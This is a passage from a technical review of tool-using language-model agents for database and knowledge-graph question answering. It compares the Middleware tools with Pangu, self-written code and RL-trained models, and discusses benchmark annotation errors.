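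The translator did badly partly because the agent spent turns on it and then wrote the final query by hand. In one task about hurricanes, the translator silently dropped a condition it could not express. These failures are a reason to doubt Middleware's functional tools, whose contribution nobody measured, but not its navigational ones. The comparison is imperfect because Middleware's functional tools check clauses the model has written rather than writing them.

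Other evidence is mixed, partly because "specialized tool" covers very different things:

- Vercel, a software company, says its internal data agent became more accurate after it removed most of its tools and let the agent query the data directly with read-only access. The old tools included a separate function for each business metric, so they were much narrower than Middleware's.
- In *AgentSM* (2026), removing composite tools reduced accuracy from 52.0 to 16.2 percent on 75 questions from Spider 2.0.
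- According to *Sophrosyne* (2026), tools that reveal a schema one table at a time save tokens but lead agents to explore irrelevant tables and write less accurate SQL. Having the database steer agents away from such tables raised accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points.

A command line is a poor substitute for SQL when the data is in tables. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) gave agents questions about GitHub issues and code changes. An agent with SQL got every answer right, while one that searched files from a command line got 52.7 percent right and cost more than six times as much. The gap narrowed after engineers fixed slow commands and five faulty reference answers. The most reliable agent had both tools and checked its SQL results against the files.

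Gu and colleagues relied on prompting alone, but training also affects how much a model gains from tools. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a gain of about 2 percent on BIRD when a 31-billion-parameter model had access to tools, and about 4 percent when it was also trained to use them through reinforcement learning. In *DualSQL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with three tools did worse when it lost any one of them, and losing the tool that runs SQL reduced performance the most.

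### BIRD, Spider 2.0 and faulty reference answers

Scores have risen a lot since the Middleware experiments. In September 2025, *Agentar-Scale-SQL* set a record of 81.67 percent on BIRD's hidden test set. This score is not directly comparable with Middleware's 42.9 percent, because the questions differ and BIRD normally supplies the hints.

Memorization makes newer scores harder to interpret. When Memon and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a question and the name of the database, it reproduced between 48 and 92 percent of the reference queries word for word, depending on the question set. They tested it on BIRD's training questions, among others. But memorization does not seem to explain most of the agent's success, because its accuracy held up when the researchers renamed every table and column and reworded the questions.

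XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is a harder test. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and some tasks take over 100 lines of SQL. On its main set of 547 questions, DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 2.2 percent and DIN-SQL scored zero. By February 2026, the agent that Khoeurn and colleagues later studied had reached 94.15 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. The software around the model still makes a large difference. Three agents on the leaderboard all use Claude 4 Sonnet, but they scored 25.8, 38.4 and 61.4 percent.

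Many of the reference answers behind these scores are wrong or ambiguous. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and two colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8 percent of a 498-question subset of BIRD's development set and in 62.8 percent of the 121 Spider 2.0 questions whose reference queries were public. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after the version used in the audit, so its error rate may since have fallen.

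The errors change which systems look best. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 agents on them. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to first, and others moved by as many as nine places.

Some of the errors are in the hints. One question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its hint and reference query both wrongly equate this with K-12, which includes kindergarten. An agent that sees such a hint is more likely to match the faulty answer, so part of the 4-point gap between Middleware and the prompt with hints may not reflect better answers. The rise from 13.8 to 38.3 percent is much harder to attribute to faulty references, because neither system had hints and both answered the same questions.

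## Middleware for knowledge bases: tools and a list of permitted actions

A list of permitted actions is easier to make for a knowledge base than for a database, because every argument to a knowledge-base tool is either a set of entities or a name from the schema. Gu and colleagues therefore tried two versions of Middleware on Freebase. In one, the model writes its calls and gets error feedback, and in the other it picks each call from a list.

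### Seven tools and numbered sets

| Type | Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | `get_relations(v)` | The relations attached to *v* |
| Navigational | `get_neighbors(v, r)` | The entities that relation *r* connects to *v* |
| Navigational | `get_attributes(v)` | The numerical attributes of *v*, such as age |
| Functional | `argmax(v, a)` and `argmin(v, a)` | The member of *v* with the highest or lowest value of *a* |
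| Functional | `intersection(v1, v2)` | The entities that two sets share |
| Functional | `count(v)` | The number of entities in *v* |

The argument *v* is either an entity or a variable. A variable is a set of entities produced by an earlier call, and variables are numbered #0, #1 and so on. The prompt includes a variable's number and the type of its members, such as rocket engines, but not the members themselves. A set of a million entities therefore takes up no more of the prompt than a set of one, and the model can pass it to the next tool.

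Most of these tools are versions of Pangu's operations. `get_neighbors` corresponds to JOIN, `intersection` to AND and `argmax` to ARGMAX, so a finished series of calls is equivalent to a query. Pangu could also compare numbers, but none of these tools can, for example, select the engines above a given thrust. The agent can't write its own query either, as the database agent could with `search_by_SQL`. Without `get_relations` or `get_neighbors`, it would therefore score zero, so Gu and colleagues saw no point in repeating their tool-removal test.

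### A question about rocket engines

The prompt includes one worked example, which asks who designed the bipropellant rocket engine that uses kerosene and has a gas-generator cycle. The software supplies the two entities, Gas-generator cycle and Kerosene. With the relation names shortened, the calls are:

1. `get_relations(Gas-generator cycle)` returns five relations, including `rocket_engines`.
2. `get_neighbors(Gas-generator cycle, rocket_engines)` stores the engines with this cycle as #0.
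3. `get_relations(Kerosene)` returns three relations, again including `rocket_engines`.
4. `get_neighbors(Kerosene, rocket_engines)` stores the kerosene engines as #1.
5. `intersection(#0, #1)` stores the engines in both sets as #2.
6. `get_relations(#2)` returns four relations, including `designed_by`.
7. `get_neighbors(#2, designed_by)` stores the designers as #3.

The model then gives #3 as its final answer. In Pangu's notation, the seven calls amount to

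`(JOIN designed_by (AND (JOIN rocket_engines Gas-generator-cycle) (JOIN rocket_engines Kerosene)))`

The relation in step 4 belongs to engine cycles, as its full name shows, although kerosene is a fuel. The tools would reject a relation that kerosene doesn't have, but they can't check whether a relation's meaning fits the question.

### Writing a thought, then choosing an action

In ReAct, the model writes its thought *r*ₜ and its call *a*ₜ together, and the two may not match. Gu and colleagues give the example of a question about a website with a particular web interface, developers.facebook.com. In its thought, the model names the right relation, `api.site`, but in its call it applies that relation to #0, a set of websites that has no such relation. With error feedback, the model corrects the call on its next attempt.

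Decoupled generation splits the step in two:

*r*ₜ ~ π₁(*r*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

*a*ₜ ~ π₂(*a*ₜ | *r*ₜ, *M*)

The model first writes a thought based on the context *c*ₜ, which holds all earlier thoughts, calls and results. A second prompt then gives it a lettered list of permitted calls, and the model chooses one by answering with its letter. The rules *M* determine which calls the environment permits at that step. For example, `get_neighbors` can only use a relation that `get_relations` has already returned for the same entity.

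For the website question, the list contains the two relations of developers.facebook.com, an option to return #0 as the answer, and an option to say that no action matches the thought. It does not contain the faulty call. The second prompt includes the thought and the list but not the history *c*ₜ, so the model only has to match a sentence to a call. All the planning happens in the thought, so a bad plan leads to a call that is valid but useless.

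### Results on KBQA-Agent

Most questions in the existing Freebase datasets need only one or two relations. Gu and colleagues therefore built KBQA-Agent, a set of 500 harder questions from GrailQA, GraphQ and ComplexWebQuestions. Each needs at least three relations, or two relations plus a count or a superlative such as "latest". They average 2.9 steps, compared with 1.4 in GrailQA.

The researchers annotated every question with a correct series of calls to their own seven tools, so a question that the tools could not handle, such as one that needed a numerical comparison, would not have qualified. The test therefore measures how well a model uses the tools but not how many real questions they cover. All systems also received the correct entities.

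The table gives F1 and, in brackets, the percentage of questions for which the system returned any answer.

| System | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| KB-Binder | 4.2 (32.8) | 5.2 (42.6) |
| StructGPT | 8.6 (54.8) | 8.4 (29.0) |
| Pangu | 18.1 (100) | 27.1 (100) |
| Middleware, error feedback | 25.3 (60.8) | 55.1 (78.0) |
| Middleware, decoupled generation | 34.3 (83.0) | 59.3 (85.8) |

KB-Binder did worst with GPT-4 even though it had 20 worked examples and the others had one. Its search was limited to two hops, too few for most of these questions.

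Pangu answered every question, but most of its answers were wrong. Middleware with decoupled generation and GPT-4 answered 85.8 percent of the questions and had more than twice Pangu's F1. A user may also prefer no answer to a wrong one, which F1 doesn't take into account.

The list of permitted actions made the agent finish more often, but it doesn't seem to have improved the finished answers. Assuming unanswered questions score zero, GPT-4's F1 on the questions it answered was about 69 with the list and 71 with error feedback. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 41 and 42. Choosing from a list ensures each call can run, but the agent can still use up its limit of 15 calls before it reaches an answer.

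Middleware's lead over Pangu is largest on counting questions, where GPT-4 scored 74.1 with Middleware's decoupled generation and 12.3 with Pangu. On questions without a count or a superlative, the scores were 61.0 and 35.6. With GPT-3.5, Middleware with error feedback scored 23.9 on these questions and Pangu scored 23.4, so nearly all of Middleware's advantage in that comparison came from counts and superlatives. Pangu's earlier tendency to prefer short plans may be part of the reason, since a count adds a step.

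The Pangu scores also come from a new version of the system. Gu and colleagues wrote it because the original code did not work with chat models such as GPT-4. The paper does not explain how the new version scores plans, and some of the gap may come from using it. The researchers also did not include a trained version of Pangu, the kind that had set records on the earlier question sets.

The four open models did worse than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Llama 2 models often failed to write a grammatical call. Decoupled generation helped the weaker models more. With it, Mistral 7B nearly matched the best score GPT-3.5 had reached with the older systems, and the larger Mixtral matched GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 gained 9.0 points from the list of permitted actions and GPT-4 only 4.2, because GPT-4 could usually recover from an error message.

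With GPT-4, decoupled generation used an average of 23,332 input tokens per question and took 20.9 seconds. Error feedback used slightly more tokens and time. Pangu used 4,676 tokens but took 67.3 seconds.

### Pasting the graph into the prompt

GPT-4 scored 0.8 with 200 triples pasted into its prompt and no tools. One of the researchers' example prompts, which has ten triples, shows why this can fail. The question is which song is the longest on a recording of Handel's *Messiah*, but all ten triples list the album's artists, and none mentions a song or its length.

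Giving the model the whole graph avoids this problem if the graph is small enough. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) compared this with tool use on random graphs whose labels are meaningless strings, so that a model can't answer from memory. The tools let the model find a node, list its neighbors, list the values of a property and record a thought. On graphs of up to 100 nodes, GPT-4.1 answered 29.2 percent of 120 questions correctly with tools and 17.5 percent with the graph in its prompt. The two methods were about equal at 150 nodes, but at 500 nodes GPT-4.1 scored 26.7 percent with tools and 10.8 percent with the graph in its prompt.

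Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 49.2 percent on graphs with 100 nodes but 4.2 percent on graphs with 500, even though the larger graphs still fit in its context window. Fitting the data in the window was therefore not enough for these 2025 models. Newer models may cope with 500 nodes, but Freebase is far larger.

GraphWalk has no counting tool, and GPT-4.1 using GraphWalk's tools got none of the 20 counting questions right. Counting was GPT-4's best category with Middleware, which suggests that a functional tool is useful for operations the model would otherwise have to do itself.

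### What remains of "discriminate"

The Middleware paper criticizes Pangu for building plans by fixed rules and using the model only to assess them. Gu and colleagues argue that this wastes the model's ability to reason about where to look. In the rocket-engine example, the model plans to search for kerosene engines separately and then combine the two sets, whereas in Pangu the model never outputs a search goal.

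The results fit this criticism, but they don't show which difference between the two systems explains them. Unlike Pangu's model, Middleware's writes thoughts, chooses what to explore and can go back to an earlier set. It also uses five times as many tokens. Nobody tested a version of Pangu in which the model writes a thought before it scores the plans, which would have shown how much the reasoning alone contributes.

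In decoupled generation, as in Pangu, a program lists what is possible and the model chooses from the list. But the model chooses one call instead of a whole plan, and it does so to carry out an intention it has already written freely. A poor choice is also easier to recover from. Pangu permanently drops a plan that falls outside the beam, whereas a Middleware agent that has explored the wrong relation still has its earlier variables and can try another relation.

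Like Pangu, decoupled generation needs a program that can list every permitted action. The examples in Gu and colleagues' selection prompt have lists of two, five and three options. These lists grow with the number of relations and variables. Four variables, for example, can form six different intersections.

SayCan, a robot system Google researchers introduced in 2022, also depends on a list of permitted actions. Its language model scores a fixed set of skills, such as picking up a sponge, and the robot cannot do anything its engineers left off the list. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that tools are harder to build for web pages and physical environments, which have no simple query interface.

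### Training a model to use the tools

AgentBench, a set of agent tests that Gu and Su helped create, includes a question-answering task over Freebase. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this task to compare prompted models with models they had trained by reinforcement learning. Their agents have seven tools, and the three named in the paper, `get_relations`, `get_neighbors` and `count`, are all Middleware tools, so the two sets are probably the same. The agents write their calls in a standard format instead of choosing them from a list.

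With prompting alone, GPT-5 scored 64.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 26.5, lower than the 14-billion-parameter version's 35.3. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter version from 33.8 to 77.0 and the 14-billion-parameter version to 72.8. A trained 3-billion-parameter version scored 55.0. These scores cannot be compared with those on KBQA-Agent because the questions differ.

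The training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a run that ended abnormally. Zhang and colleagues also had an older copy of the model choose some of the steps, so the agent would try a wider range of paths. In a separate test of the 14-billion-parameter model, leaving out the older copy lowered the score on the Freebase task from 67.7 to 55.7.

The comparison with GPT-5 is somewhat uneven because the Qwen models were trained on many questions in the same environment with the same tools, while GPT-5 had only one worked example. But the results show that a fairly small model can learn to call these tools reliably without a list of permitted actions. This weakens the case for decoupled generation, which helped most with models that often wrote invalid calls.

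### The task or the interface

A model trained this way may have learned how to search a knowledge base, or only how to operate these particular tools. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by renaming the tools in AgentBench without changing what they do. (The first author is Weizheng Gu of Peking University, not Yu Gu.) They used synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another, and kept the descriptions of what each tool does.

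On the Freebase task, the score of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on recordings of successful runs fell from 35.4 to 25.0 when synonyms replaced the names, and to 28.3 when symbols did. Two smaller models from the same family lost about 5 and 7 points on average. All three models lost much more on a shopping task, between 49 and 57 points. The Freebase losses are hard to distinguish from chance, because GPT-3.5, which had no such training, gained 11 points on that task when the names changed.

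Weizheng Gu and colleagues also gave the agents both the old and new names at once. In a household task, the trained agents used the old names about 10 to 15 times as often as the new ones, but on the Freebase task they used both about equally. The agents therefore seem to have learned more than the tools' names. But they had all learned by imitating recordings, so the result may not hold for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

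Zhang and colleagues found that training on other tasks lowered scores on the Freebase task. They trained four 14-billion-parameter models, one each on databases, shopping, household tasks and operating-system commands. These scored between 22 and 31, below the untrained model's 35.3. Training on Freebase raised the database score from 48.4 to 57.6 but lowered the household score from 8.7 to 4.6.

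A model may adapt more easily to a new graph than to a new set of tools. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents KG-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model with four tools that look up relations or entities one step away. After training on Freebase questions, it reportedly kept its accuracy on other graphs, including Wikidata, without retraining. Because the tools stayed the same, the model had to handle new relation names but not a new way of looking them up. It also trained on small extracts of Freebase within two steps of each question's entities, rather than on the whole graph.

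### Ready-made tools and self-written code

A current model can also write its own search code instead of using ready-made tools. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, October 2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-6-Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The questions covered products, academic papers and biomedicine, and often required the agent to read text as well as follow relations. The ready-made tools could search for a node, return its record, list up to 20 of its neighbors and show the schema. In the other approach, the model had direct access to the whole graph as text files.

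The researchers also varied whether the agent could write Python. The table shows the percentage of 710 questions for which its top-ranked answer was correct.

| | Ready-made graph tools | Raw files |
|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| With Python | 74.2 | 75.2 |

Python helped much more with raw files than with ready-made tools. Without it, the agent had to search the files with shell commands and often printed entire records. The agent also needed to see results and revise its code. It scored 69.0 when it could run only one Python program per question. Working with raw files and Python cost 0.50 cents per question, compared with 0.33 cents for the graph tools alone.

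Self-written code beat the graph tools by 2.4 points, or about 17 questions, in one run of each version. If a fifth of the outcomes changed between runs, as Khoeurn and colleagues found for their database agent, a shift of about 12 questions would be normal. The lead could therefore be due to chance, and the 1-point lead over tools with Python could be even more easily. On the product questions, the graph tools did slightly better. The 6.9-point gain from adding Python to the raw files is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

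The limit of 20 neighbors also held back the ready-made tools, a disadvantage Middleware's tools don't have. For one question, the agent had to find papers on data quality by researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands. The university has 66 authors in the graph, but the tool showed only 20, and the agent using it never found the right paper. The agent with raw files collected all 236 papers by the 66 authors and compared them with the 86 papers on data quality.

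With Middleware's variables, an agent could do the same in three calls to `get_neighbors` and one to `intersection`, plus the calls that look up relations. Self-written code led the plain graph tools by 9.0 points on the 100 questions where both tool-using agents listed neighbors at least ten times, and by 1.3 points on the other 610. Much of the code's advantage may come from handling large sets at once, which a better set of tools could also do. But Middleware's tools cannot read the text attached to a node, and many of these questions require reading it.

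Bai and colleagues did not test their agent on a graph as large as Freebase. Their graphs have at most 18 relation types and 1.9 million entities, while Freebase has about 19,000 relation types and 45 million entities. Three-quarters of the agent's programs scanned in full the node records from the files, which would be far slower on Freebase. They suggest that an agent could write its code on top of a database for graphs of that size, but they did not compare their approach with an agent that writes database queries.

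Code that an agent writes itself also needs stronger safeguards than the seven Middleware tools do, since those tools can only read. Because the agent could run any shell command, Bai and colleagues made the graph files read-only and blocked its commands from using the network.
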